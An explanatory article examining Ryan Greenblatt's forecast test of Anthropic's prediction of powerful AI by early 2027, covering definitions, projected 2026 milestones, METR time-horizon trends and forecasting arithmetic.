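# Ryan Greenblatt's test of Anthropic's prediction of AGI by early 2027

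## What did Anthropic predict, and what would make it true or false?

In March 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It used the term for systems that match or beat Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. Many people would call such a system AGI (artificial general intelligence), a loose term for AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

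Ryan Greenblatt examined the prediction in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a post on the blog of Redwood Research, which does technical AI safety research. He wanted a version of the prediction precise enough to come out true or false. Announcing the post on 3 November 2025, Greenblatt (2025) said he was also giving a timeline of earlier milestones "so we can (hopefully) update before it is too late". He put the chance of the prediction coming true at about 6%, though he thought AI of this kind was more likely than not within ten years.

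Greenblatt was then Redwood's chief scientist and had worked there since December 2021. By late November 2026, METR listed him among its technical staff. The move matters a little because METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, produces the main data for judging his forecast. He is not among the eleven contributors to METR's latest capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), but Megan Kinniment, its first-listed contributor, was among the people he thanked for comments or discussion in 2025. METR staff also worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR published the resulting *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) under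 its own name alone, and it is unclear whether Greenblatt took part. His forecast was public long before any of these measurements.

### How sure was Anthropic?

What Anthropic predicted depends on which of its statements one reads. The idea goes back to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might take much longer. He gave no probability for the 2026 date.

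On 6 March 2025, in its advice to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for a national AI plan, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". This is still only a possibility, and the range runs to the end of 2027. In the same document, the company wrote much more firmly that powerful AI technology "will be built during this Administration", which means before the end of January 2029. Greenblatt took that to imply a probability of perhaps 80% by then, and pointed out that someone could believe it and still put the probability by early 2027 at only 25%.

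Anthropic made the strong version of the prediction in the blog post presenting its submission: "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It attributed this to Amodei's essay, but Greenblatt noted that Amodei had written something substantially weaker there. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, also gave Politico the same two dates that month, in an interview that Willison excerpted in *5 Questions for Jack Clark*. Greenblatt reports that in September 2025 Clark confirmed that something like this was still the company's view.

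Greenblatt read "we expect" as a probability above 50%. Other phrases from Anthropic and Amodei, such as "could" or "pretty well on track", sounded to him more like a substantial chance, perhaps above 25%. He settled on about 50% as a working assumption. He also doubted that Anthropic's staff agreed on the prediction. He knew of nobody there besides Amodei and Clark with timelines this short, though he thought many of their colleagues had timelines only somewhat longer.

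How much a missed deadline should change our minds depends on the probability we assume Anthropic meant. If it meant 50%, it gave a miss a probability of 0.50, while Greenblatt, at 6%, gave it 0.94. A miss would then shift the odds towards Greenblatt by a modest factor of 0.94/0.50, or about 1.9. If Anthropic meant only 25%, the factor would be 0.94/0.75, or about 1.25, and a miss would be very weak evidence. If powerful AI does arrive in time, the odds shift towards Anthropic by a factor of 0.50/0.06, or about 8, again assuming it meant 50%. Greenblatt made the point about a miss without the arithmetic, saying that well-calibrated 50% forecasts fail half the time, so nobody should change their mind too much over this one. But he thought the people who made the prediction should admit it if it failed, and he wished they had also said what they expected to see along the way.

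### What counts as powerful AI

Amodei's definition has stayed the same since 2024, and *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) repeats it in full. Powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can use whatever a person working remotely can use (text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard, the internet), with more skill than the most capable humans. It can complete tasks that take hours, days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification when it needs to. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment or robots through a computer. The hardware used to train it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together. Amodei summarizes this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

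The government submission has a less detailed list, which includes the phrase "country of geniuses" but no figures for copies or speed. Greenblatt used the full version. He argued that the two descriptions are similar and that Anthropic would have misled its readers if it had meant something much weaker.

There is no agreed way to check whether a machine is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner", so Greenblatt asked what work such a system could take over. He inferred three things, and invited corrections from anyone who knew that Anthropic meant something else:

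1. **AI research.** The AI can advance AI without human help, at least as fast as human researchers would. People may still answer a rare question about priorities. The comparison assumes a fixed supply of data and computing power, so the AI need not be able to gather new data from the physical world.
2. **Remote scientific work.** In most relevant fields, the AI can do virtually all the research and development that people could do remotely at any one company or laboratory, once it has the necessary background. It need not do this for every company at once, since there may not be enough computing power.
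3. **Remote white-collar jobs.** The AI can do the vast majority of office jobs that people can do remotely. Again this need not happen everywhere at once, but given the millions of copies in Amodei's description, Greenblatt guessed that there would be enough capacity for more than a quarter of such work in the United States, if regulation allowed it.

All three concern what the AI can do, so a company that has such a system but chooses to keep its human researchers would still pass.

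### The deadline, and who could tell

Greenblatt would count the prediction as clearly false if, by the start of July 2027, AIs obviously do not seem capable of any of the three. He took "early 2027" to mean the first third of the year, but allowed the first half to be charitable. Someone defending Anthropic could argue for a deadline of the end of December 2027, because the submission's wording is "late 2026 or 2027". As of 6 December 2026, just under seven months remain before Greenblatt's date.

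Under Greenblatt's rule, the prediction would be neither clearly false nor quite true if an AI could run AI research by itself but could not replace most accountants or chemists. He therefore looks first at AI research, which he treats as the minimum that Anthropic must have been predicting.

It is also the easiest of the three to judge. AI companies will try hard to automate their own research as soon as they can, and their employees will know whether it worked. In other professions, someone first has to give the AI the knowledge the job requires, and employers may be slow to adopt AI. An AI could therefore be capable of most office work for some time before anyone demonstrated that it was.

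The people best placed to judge whether the prediction has come true work inside the AI companies. Anthropic predicted that powerful AI would exist by early 2027 but did not promise to release it, so a model that outsiders have never used could meet the prediction. Greenblatt still expected strong public evidence to follow fairly soon, through the release of that model or one close to it, or through credible disclosure. Disclosure so far has been partial. METR could publish its main conclusions about Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. An outsider who wants to know in July 2027 whether AI is running the research at Anthropic may have to rely on METR's conclusions without seeing the evidence behind them.

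### What Anthropic said about the date in 2026

In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be one to two years away, or considerably further. He thought there was "a decent chance" of the shorter wait and "a very strong chance" that it would come in the next few years. The shorter wait would end between January 2027 and January 2028, so the original date had become the early end of a range.

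In May, Clark gave probabilities for a narrower event, an AI system that can train a more powerful successor with no human involved. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that he put the chance at 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. This is close to Greenblatt's test for AI research and arguably easier, since the AI doesn't have to keep pace with human researchers. If powerful AI has to be able to do at least this much, Clark's figures imply at most a 30% chance that it arrives by 2027, well below the 50% Greenblatt had assumed. In a talk at Oxford the same month, Clark predicted a breakthrough worthy of a Nobel Prize within a year, but one made by humans and AI together, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic co-founder says AI-enabled breakthrough worthy of a Nobel Prize possible* (2026).

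In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called powerful AI "likely" if the scaling laws, the observed pattern that AI models get predictably better with more computing power, held for another year or two. He sounds more confident than in January, but the earliest date this implies is now June 2027, a month before Greenblatt's deadline. Anthropic's policy page still says the company expects powerful AI, as the 2025 blog post did, but now gives the timing as "in the next few years" instead of a specific date. It also describes somewhat less capable systems, smarter than Nobel Prize winners in "many" fields rather than the submission's "most disciplines".

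So Anthropic softened the prediction during 2026. Amodei and Clark no longer say they expect AGI by early 2027, but nothing they have said rules it out, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have explicitly withdrawn the prediction.

A further complication is that Anthropic has wanted to go slower since the autumn. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI, and that companies should slow down to let safety work catch up. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI in a loop. Anthropic itself will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it has delayed the initial training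 of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Parekh (2026) reported in his newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*.

If powerful AI hasn't arrived by July 2027, people may argue that Anthropic could have built it and held back. A six-week delay would be a weak excuse, because it would make the prediction false only if powerful AI would otherwise have arrived between mid-May and the end of June. The extra "year or two" that Amodei hoped a wider slowdown might provide would be a much better excuse, but that slowdown would need other companies and governments to join in.

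### Two ways to measure progress before the deadline

Greenblatt tracked two quantities that rise gradually, because checking only whether powerful AI exists yet would reveal little about how close it is.

One is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long a skilled human would need. In a passage of his January essay excerpted by the blogger skybrian, Amodei mentioned METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four human hours of work at 50% reliability. This means the model finishes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours, though it may need only minutes for each. It succeeds more often on shorter tasks, and its time horizon is shorter at a stricter standard, such as 90%.

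METR makes these measurements on its own tasks and compares the AI with contractors. Greenblatt was interested in a slightly different measure, the internal time horizon. It uses engineering tasks picked at random inside an AI company and compares the AI with a normal engineer there who has the right skills but no special knowledge of the task. Nobody publishes that number. Greenblatt guessed that it was about half of METR's, so four hours on METR's tasks would be about two hours inside the company. He said this estimate was rough and that he didn't know whether the ratio would hold.

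The other quantity is the engineer speed-up. A speed-up of two means that AI's help is worth as much to the company as having all its research engineers work twice as fast at everything in their job, including design and meetings. For example, if an engineer spends half the week writing code, an AI that made coding instantaneous would let them finish a week's work in half a week, which is a speed-up of two. The speed-up could exceed two only if the AI also helped with the rest of the job.

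This is why Greenblatt preferred the measure to the share of code that AI writes, which Amodei had forecast for 2025 and early 2026. Greenblatt estimated that AI probably wrote most of the code that Anthropic's staff committed in autumn 2025, yet employees reported that Claude made them only 20 to 40% faster. Even the speed-up overstates how much faster the models improve, because AI progress also depends on computing power and data, which faster engineers do not supply. The speed-up is also hard to observe. Estimates of it rely largely on what engineers believe about their own work, and Greenblatt expected people to argue over it.

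## What did the prediction imply for 2026, and what did Greenblatt expect instead?

If Anthropic was right, waiting until July 2027 to find out would leave nobody time to change their plans. Greenblatt therefore wanted predictions for 2026 that Anthropic would expect to come true and he would not, and that would change his mind a good deal if they did. Apart from Amodei's forecasts about how much code AI would write, Greenblatt knew of nothing the company had said about what early 2026 should look like, so he worked out the intermediate predictions himself in his post for Redwood Research.

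To work out what the prediction implied for 2026, Greenblatt had to guess how Anthropic expected AI to progress. He assumed that Anthropic expected fairly smooth progress, with no single breakthrough causing a large jump. This seems a fair reading, since Amodei bases his expectation on scaling laws, which describe steady improvement. The assumption also makes it possible to work backwards, because if AI can do everything in March 2027, it must already be able to do most things a few months earlier. But it limits the test, because if powerful AI came from a sudden breakthrough, 2026 might look quite ordinary until near the end, and missed milestones would be weak evidence against the prediction.

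Greenblatt supposed that powerful AI would finish training at the start of March 2027. If Anthropic's probability was above 50%, that date is roughly its median estimate, and the company must also have seen a substantial chance (presumably over 25%) of powerful AI before October 2026. So Anthropic would have found faster timelines than Greenblatt's plausible. A timeline two or three months slower than his could still meet the July deadline.

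### Compressing AI 2027

Greenblatt took the order of events from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed forecast about OpenBrain, a fictional AI company whose models take over more and more of its research. He thought the forecast roughly matched what Anthropic expected. He also thought powerful AI was very unlikely to arrive by early 2027 unless AI greatly sped up AI research, so he could safely assume at least that speedup.

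The first big milestone in the scenario is the "superhuman coder", in March 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, define this as an AI that does the coding part of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, using only 5% of its computing power. The AI need not be good at deciding which experiments to run. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, an AI that does the best human researcher's whole job, also much faster, follows in August 2027, and by December OpenBrain has AI that is better than the best human at every cognitive task.

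Greenblatt placed powerful AI, which is not one of these milestones, halfway between the superhuman AI researcher and a "superhuman remote worker". That put it in September 2027 in the scenario. He judged that the real world in October 2025 was about where the scenario had been in June 2025, or four months behind. For instance, AI in the scenario was making algorithmic research about 1.25 times as fast by that October, while he estimated that the real figure was 1.1 times or possibly less.

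The rest is arithmetic. From June 2025 to September 2027 is 27 months. Anthropic's date is six months earlier than September and the world started four months late, so the same progress has to fit into 17 months:

(27 − 10) / 27 ≈ 0.63

Greenblatt rounded this to 60%. The scenario has six months between the superhuman coder and powerful AI, which shrinks to about three and a half months at 60%. Full automation of research engineering therefore has to happen in mid-November 2026 or soon after. He estimated the earlier milestones by judgement, assuming that progress speeds up along the way, and admitted to being "a bit opinionated" about the exact numbers.

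The September date is probably the least certain step. In the June 2027 chapter of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain already has a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", Anthropic's phrase. At that point AI makes the company's algorithmic progress ten times as fast, and removing the human researchers would slow research by half. The AIs alone would still outpace a company of humans, which is enough to meet Greenblatt's test for AI research, though powerful AI must also handle science and office work. If we use June instead, the scenario spans 24 months, the factor becomes 17/24, or about 0.71, and research engineering is fully automated around the end of 2026. This delay of about six weeks is small compared with the gap between this timeline and what Greenblatt expected.

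Even before it was compressed, the scenario was faster than Kokotajlo and colleagues' median forecasts. They added a note in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, and that their medians were somewhat later. In April 2025, Lifland's median for the superhuman coder alone was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028, each with an 80% interval starting in 2026. The proposed timeline requires the superhuman coder by about December 2026, at the early edge of both intervals.

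### The milestones

The task lengths below are internal time horizons at 50% reliability.

| Date | Length of task AI usually completes | Engineer speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (start) | 1.5 hours | 1.3x |
| March 2026 | a day | 1.8x |
| June 2026 | two weeks | almost 3x |
| September 2026 | many months | about 5x |
| December 2026 | full automation of research engineering | |
| February 2027 | full automation of AI research | |
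| March 2027 | powerful AI | |

Greenblatt also described what each stage would look like inside the company. By March 2026, engineers would write very little code by hand and spend their time managing AIs. The AIs could usually make the company's real training code or inference code (which runs finished models) substantially more efficient, matching improvements that would take a human expert a few days.

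In June an AI can usually handle a hard but self-contained project. Greenblatt's example is writing production-ready software to run the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 efficiently on Amazon's Trainium chip. On easy-to-check tasks of about 30 minutes, AIs are now more reliable than nearly all human engineers, even when the humans get a week.

By September, AIs complete 90% of the tasks that would take an engineer a few weeks. With a bit of management, they can do the job of a junior research engineer. They still have odd gaps in their skills and fail at many tasks that only the best engineers can finish in a week, but they have become good at noticing when they fail. In October or November, they can usually rebuild something as large as the compiler for the Rust programming language from scratch in another language, with similar performance, and do it about 30 times as fast as a small human team.

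After that, the timeline depends on AI improving AI. AIs help fill the remaining gaps, and they can do research engineering without humans by December and the rest of AI research two months later. Other fields lag a little behind but catch up quickly, because the AIs are finding ways to learn a new field from less data and helping to collect that data.

These last steps are the most speculative. Greenblatt assumed that AI would have a larger effect on productivity at each level of capability than he himself expected, because he thought this was closer to Anthropic's view. He acknowledged that Anthropic might instead expect less acceleration and think that little work remains between automated engineering and powerful AI. The milestones up to September are therefore a better test than the later ones, and they come early enough to be useful.

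### What Greenblatt expected

Greenblatt expected that by the end of 2026, AI would speed up engineers by 1.75x and typically complete tasks of nearly a day. The proposed timeline has almost exactly the same figures for March, and he said December would probably resemble its description of March in other ways too. His forecast takes fourteen months to reach that point instead of five, so it is slower by a factor of 2.8. He described it as "roughly 3-4x slower", at least until AI greatly accelerates AI research.

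His figures were medians, and he was far from certain of them. In the same Redwood Research post, he gave about a 15% chance that by the end of 2026 AI would be worth more to an AI company than making all its engineers ten times faster. By early 2027, he expected a speed-up of perhaps 2x and AIs that succeed more often than not at a full day's work.

The forecast for task length is mostly an extrapolation. Greenblatt expected the time horizon to double about every 5.5 months over the next year or two, and thought a somewhat shorter doubling time quite likely. Starting from 1.5 hours in October 2025, fourteen months of this gives

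1.5 hours × 2^(14/5.5) ≈ 9 hours

by December 2026, or about one working day.

The proposed timeline, by contrast, requires the time horizon to double every 1.4 months on average. Two weeks of work is about 80 hours, or 53 times the starting value, so reaching it takes between five and six doublings in the eight months from October to June. The doublings would also have to speed up. Reaching one day by March takes a doubling about every two months, and going from one day to two weeks between March and June takes one about every 0.9 months. Greenblatt put the required doubling time at under one month. He added that, given his view of what AI at this level can do, all this would have to happen before AI had made AI research even twice as fast.

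The proposed timeline requires a time horizon of 80 hours in June 2026, far more than either past trend gives. Lifland and Jurkovic noted that the time horizon in METR's data doubled about every 7 months over 2019 to 2025, but about every 3.5 months from 2024 onwards, based on few data points. One reader told Greenblatt that the faster rate was the right one. The time horizon reaches 6 hours by December 2026 at the slower rate, and 24 hours, or three working days, at the faster one. Someone who believed in the faster rate would have good reason to think Greenblatt too cautious, but even that rate gives only about 7 hours in June.

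All these figures are for tasks inside the company. To test them, Greenblatt suggested halving METR's published time horizons. His December forecast then corresponds to about 18 hours on METR's tasks, and the proposed timeline's June milestone to about 160. The ratio was a guess based on models of the preceding six months or so. But at a 5.5-month doubling time, the internal time horizon in June would be about 4 hours, compared with about 80 in the proposed timeline. That difference, a factor of about 20, would still be clear if the conversion were off by a factor of two or even four.

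METR might also run out of hard tasks. Greenblatt warned that by the end of 2026, METR's task suite might no longer give a meaningful figure, and that people would then have to rely on other benchmarks and user reports.

The two forecasts are harder to tell apart by engineer speed-up. The proposed timeline has a speed-up of almost 3x in June, while Greenblatt presumably expected less than the 1.75x he forecast for the end of the year. Engineers could easily misjudge their own productivity by that much.

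### What each outcome should change

Greenblatt wrote down in advance what he would conclude from each of four ways 2026 might go. This is useful because people on either side of an argument about AI can usually interpret the same events as support for their view.

If 2026 went roughly as Greenblatt expected, he would shift his forecasts slightly later. He would think faster-than-trend progress less likely and lower his probability that AI research would be fully automated before 2029 "by a decent amount". He would also become more confident that current methods will keep improving quickly and lead to powerful AI within 15 years, probably within 10. He would still find a speed-up of more than 5x before 2029 entirely plausible.

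Greenblatt expects that he will probably shift slightly towards later dates. He explains that this is consistent with his current forecast because the likely small shift is balanced by an unlikely but large shift towards earlier dates.

Greenblatt thought the same outcome would "pretty dramatically falsify" Anthropic's current view. He said the company should then admit the mistake, put more weight on trends like the time horizon, and be somewhat more conservative in general. He expected that Anthropic could use its inside information to tell by the end of 2026 that it was going to be wrong. He thought it might have substantial evidence by the middle of the year, or even when he was writing.

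If the proposed timeline instead held through June, with engineers about three times as fast and AIs usually finishing tasks of several weeks, Greenblatt would "update aggressively" and expect AI to speed up engineering more than tenfold by the end of the year. He would put the chance of full automation of AI research before May 2027 at perhaps 20%, with a median of around mid-2029. His probability of powerful AI by early 2027 would rise to 15%, with 25% by mid-2028 and a median of the start of 2031, though he had thought less about these numbers. Anthropic should presumably become somewhat more confident in its prediction.

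Even if every milestone were met for eight months, Greenblatt would raise his probability that the prediction is right only from 6% to 15%. Much of his disagreement with Anthropic must therefore concern the later part of the timeline, after AI has become very good at engineering. Someone who shared Anthropic's view of that part would raise their probability far more if progress were on schedule in June.

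Progress might also be clearly slower than either forecast, with AI not speeding up engineers much by late 2026, or even slowing them down. Greenblatt would then expect powerful AI to arrive later and would see a higher chance that it won't arrive anytime soon. Anthropic should change its mind even more in this case than if his own forecast came true. He mentioned that AI companies could then get into serious financial trouble, but guessed that progress somewhat below his forecast would still keep investment high.

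Finally, 2026 might be faster than Greenblatt expected but slower than the proposed timeline. He would then conclude that AI progress was accelerating earlier and more strongly than he had thought, and he would put more weight on shorter timelines and on current methods being enough. Anthropic should probably move towards longer timelines, depending on the details. This is the only one of the four outcomes in which both sides should move towards each other. It covers a wide range, from AIs that can do a little more than a day's work in December to AIs that can do nearly all research engineering, and Greenblatt gave no probabilities for what he would believe at different points within that range.

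## Why did Greenblatt put the chance at about 6%?

Greenblatt's main reason was that AI would have to improve far faster than any trend he knew of. The best of these trends was METR's record of time horizons. He wrote in his Redwood Research post that if this trend continued, by the end of 2026 AI would complete about half of the METR-style tasks that take a person 16 hours and about 80% of those that take 3 hours. In the proposed timeline, AI does all of an AI company's research engineering by then.

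METR's tasks are also easy to check. Greenblatt equates 16 hours on them with only about a working day of engineering inside an AI company. An AI that fails at half of all day-long jobs can't replace engineers, though it can be very useful to them.

Greenblatt also thought AI would need another year or more to reach top scores on SWE-bench, RE-Bench and Terminal-Bench, which he considered much easier than automating engineering at an AI company. He expected full automation to take probably more than a year after that, and quite possibly a few years.

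### The jump that did not come in 2025

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt took the possibility of very fast AI progress seriously. AI companies were scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. He thought this might produce an 8-hour time horizon on METR's tasks by the summer, as he recalled in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). When OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, METR measured its time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes.

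Progress had sped up somewhat. The doubling time was around 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. But Greenblatt noted that a single jump, OpenAI's release of o3, could explain the improvement, and that progress since then had been closer to the old rate. He forecast a doubling time of about 170 days, or roughly 5.5 months, over the next two years.

The exact rate makes little difference to the argument. Even if the time horizon kept doubling every 135 days after GPT-5's release, it would be only a little over 30 hours at the end of 2026. That is far less than the many months of work that AI can do by September in the proposed timeline.

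After this review, Greenblatt lowered his probability of full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%. His probability for the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%, partly because a year of steady growth had made the trend a better guide to the longer term. If task length doubled every 170 days, AI would not complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability until about 2029. Reaching that point by the start of 2028 would require a doubling time of 96 days, which he gave perhaps a 25% chance. So even before he wrote about Anthropic, he had concluded that full automation of AI research before 2028 would mostly require a large breakthrough.

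### Could progress outrun the trend?

One argument for faster progress is that AI already helps with AI research, so the research should accelerate well before AI can do all of it. Greenblatt replied that engineers can become much faster before AI progress does. He had modelled this in an earlier post. Suppose AI makes engineers X times as fast. Engineering is only part of the labour in AI research, so he treated this as making all researchers X^0.7 times as fast. Experiments also need computing power, so research itself speeds up by only (X^0.7)^0.6, or X^0.42. Finally, better research accounts for at most 65% of AI progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more data. This gives

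pace of AI progress = 1 + 0.65 × (X^0.42 − 1)

Doubling engineers' speed therefore makes AI progress about 1.2 times as fast, and quadrupling it makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. Greenblatt called these values charitable to the other side. His central estimate for a doubling was 1.15.

In the post about Anthropic, he wrote that even a tenfold engineer speed-up might make AI progress only around 70% faster. The formula above gives more than that, about 2.1 times the former pace. But the lower figure fits his central estimate. If research accounts for 55% of progress, which was his own best guess, then getting 1.15 from a speed-up of two requires an exponent of about 0.35 instead of 0.42, and

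1 + 0.55 × (10^0.35 − 1) ≈ 1.7

At 1.7 times the pace, a doubling time of 5.5 months shrinks to a little over three months, and at 2.1 times the pace it shrinks to about two and a half. The proposed timeline requires a doubling time of less than one month while engineers are still far from ten times as fast.

The exponents are guesses, and the model only covers AI doing the kinds of work people do. AI might instead generate huge amounts of training data for its successors. Largely for reasons like this, Greenblatt gave a 15% chance that AI that could do 8-hour tasks inside a company would more than double the pace of AI progress. He also thought that AI's help would bring full automation substantially closer. In one simple version of his model, that help shortened the wait for a superhuman coder from five years to three and a half, but the pace of progress took three years to double.

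Others told Greenblatt that reinforcement learning had yet to be scaled up well. This method trains models in "environments", which are practice tasks with a way of scoring the result. They argued that companies had been using poor environments and that AI would leap ahead with good ones. In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Greenblatt replied that better environments had probably already driven a substantial part of the progress since late 2024, so further improvements were part of the trend. Each advance can look big enough to break the trend to people inside a company, but the trend depends on a steady supply of such advances.

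He made a similar point about training runs that go wrong. Companies often botch their largest runs, and they will probably continue to, because once they master one scale they move to a larger one. Even if fixing the mistakes helped as much as having four times the computing power, it would add only about half a year of progress. Greenblatt admitted that he had put too much weight on a sudden gain from reinforcement learning at the start of 2025.

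The trend might also speed up by itself. Someone who can complete a project lasting several months can probably complete one lasting several years, because the longer project needs few new skills. If the same holds for AI, each doubling should eventually take less time than the one before. Greenblatt agreed that this would matter in the long run. But people need different skills for a project of several months than for a task of a day or a week, and he expected AI to acquire such general skills at longer task lengths than people do. For Anthropic's prediction to come true, the speedup would have to take almost full effect within the next two doublings, at task lengths of about 2 to 8 hours. He thought one could fit a curve like that to the past data, but only by choosing its parameters for that purpose.

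Greenblatt gave a 10 to 15% chance that an upward bend would halve the average doubling time before AI could reliably do month-long tasks. This was one of his main disagreements with Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, who gave about 35%.

*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* makes a version of the argument that Greenblatt's reply doesn't address. Its author accepts that METR's figures probably grow exponentially, but thinks they understate progress because they hold reliability fixed at every task length, even though people also fail more often at longer tasks. The author argues that the task length at which AI starts to do worse than people probably grows hyperbolically, which means it would become infinite at a finite date. The author doesn't think METR's current data on human performance are good enough to predict that date accurately.

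A breakthrough could overtake all of these trends, and Greenblatt thought that powerful AI by early 2027 would probably need one. He counted perhaps two breakthroughs in 20 years that had massively broken the trend. They were large-scale deep learning, starting with the image-recognition program AlexNet, and generative pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text by predicting what comes next, starting with GPT-1. That is about one every ten years, though he could also accept one every seven or every twenty. At one every ten years, the chance of at least one in the 20 months between his post and July 2027 is

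1 − e^(−20/120) ≈ 15%

The breakthrough would also have to come early and be large enough. Greenblatt expected big advances to take effect gradually, as people learn how to use them. If his whole 6% came from breakthroughs, about two in five of them would have to produce powerful AI before the deadline, which seems like a lot. So 6% looks high by his own argument. He said he reached that figure after giving some weight to people who expect powerful AI very soon, including Amodei.

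Greenblatt had the most sympathy for people who thought the trend was too recent to trust. They pointed out that AI had gone from doing hardly any software engineering on its own to being fairly good at it in a year and a half. Another year and a half of similar progress might be enough to automate the whole job, especially once companies trained AI specifically for long tasks. Every benchmark anyone could name looked likely to be solved within a year or two, so Greenblatt's case depended on extrapolating an abstract quantity beyond all of them.

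He conceded much of this. The trend is nearly seven years old if it starts with GPT-2, but he considered the measurements for GPT-2 and GPT-3 dubious, and without them it is only three and a half years old. People had been using it to make predictions for an even shorter time, and they might have picked it from many possible trends because it happened to look regular. Because of these doubts, he gave as much as a 15% chance that engineers would be sped up more than tenfold by the end of 2026.

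### Why good engineering might not be enough

Greenblatt thought powerful AI by early 2027 would be less likely than not even if AI fully automated engineering by the end of 2026. He extended METR's trend to the point where AI reliably does tasks lasting several months, but only to get a rough lower bound on the time until powerful AI. This method assumes that AI at that point automates engineering and that powerful AI follows soon afterwards.

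One reason was that real work is messier than benchmark tasks, so an AI's time horizon in practice is probably a good deal shorter. AI companies can reduce the difference by training models on their own code and on AI research tasks. The kind of task turned out to matter even more than he thought. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he estimated that AI's time horizon is around 20 times longer on especially easy-to-check software tasks than on METR's tasks, correcting his earlier estimate of about 4 times.

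METR also compares AI with good software engineers, while full automation requires beating the best research engineers at the hardest tasks. On some tasks, an ordinary engineer takes far longer than an excellent one or can't finish at all. Greenblatt observed that AI often takes more than a year to go from beating decent professionals at something to beating the best ones.

He also expected a few skills to take longer to automate. AI might do almost everything in engineering, including very impressive things, and still lack some abilities that current training methods have trouble producing. Most tasks of moderate length don't need these abilities, but an AI can't take over the whole job without them. METR's trend may already account for this, since longer tasks require a wider range of skills. If so, progress needn't fall below the trend, but full automation might not come until AI reaches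 a surprisingly long time horizon, perhaps when it can reliably do many year-long tasks. According to Redwood Research, Greenblatt's median estimate in August 2025 was that research engineering would be fully automated around two years after AI could reliably do month-long benchmark tasks, even with AI helping.

Then AI would have to go from automating engineering to doing nearly everything else. Greenblatt thought this might take one to four years, though he was sympathetic to arguments that it could be quick. An AI that automates engineering might soon automate the rest of AI research, and that research might soon produce AI that can do nearly anything. But either step could take longer than expected. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Greenblatt put full automation of AI research at around 2030 or 2031, and AI that beats all humans at their jobs at around 2033. He said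 that if he saw AI research fully automated, he would expect the later milestone within about a year.

### Replies on LessWrong

The post also appeared on LessWrong, a forum with many readers interested in AI and forecasting. One commenter thought the doubling time was 3.45 months and cited the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, where AI from OpenAI and Google had reached gold-medal level in 2025. Contestants have an average of 90 minutes per problem, and gold required about five correct answers out of six. An AI that solves 90-minute problems 80% of the time would win gold about two times in three, if its successes are independent. OpenAI expected to release a model with gold-level ability around the end of the year, and a 3.45-month doubling time gives a time horizon of 98 minutes at 80% reliability for December 2025.

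The numbers match well, but two results on the same six problems are weak evidence of how reliable an AI is, and competition mathematics is not software engineering. In his Redwood Research post on reinforcement learning, Greenblatt had already guessed that the advance behind OpenAI's result was worth less than three months of progress in software engineering. He answered the commenter by repeating his forecast of 5.5 months. Even at the commenter's rate, Anthropic's prediction would be far off the trend.

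Another commenter checked the 6% with Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates how likely something is to happen from how often it has happened so far. After S successes in T trials, the probability of success in the next trial is (S + 1)/(T + 2). METR's exponential trend had held for six years out of six. The probability that it holds for a seventh year is therefore 7/8, and if it does, the probability for an eighth is 8/9. Multiplying these gives 7/9, which leaves a 22% chance that the trend breaks within two years. The commenter assumed that half of breaks would be upward, which gives an 11% chance of an upward break. Since some upward breaks would be too small to make Anthropic's prediction come true, the commenter called this an upper bound and found 6% plausible.

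Sevilla and Erdil (2022) showed in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* that the rule gives different answers if we count in decades instead of years. To avoid this, they proposed that if something has not happened in T years, the chance that it also doesn't happen in the next t years is 1/(1 + t/T). For T = 6 and t = 2, this gives a 25% chance of a break, or 12.5% for an upward one, so the unit hardly matters here.

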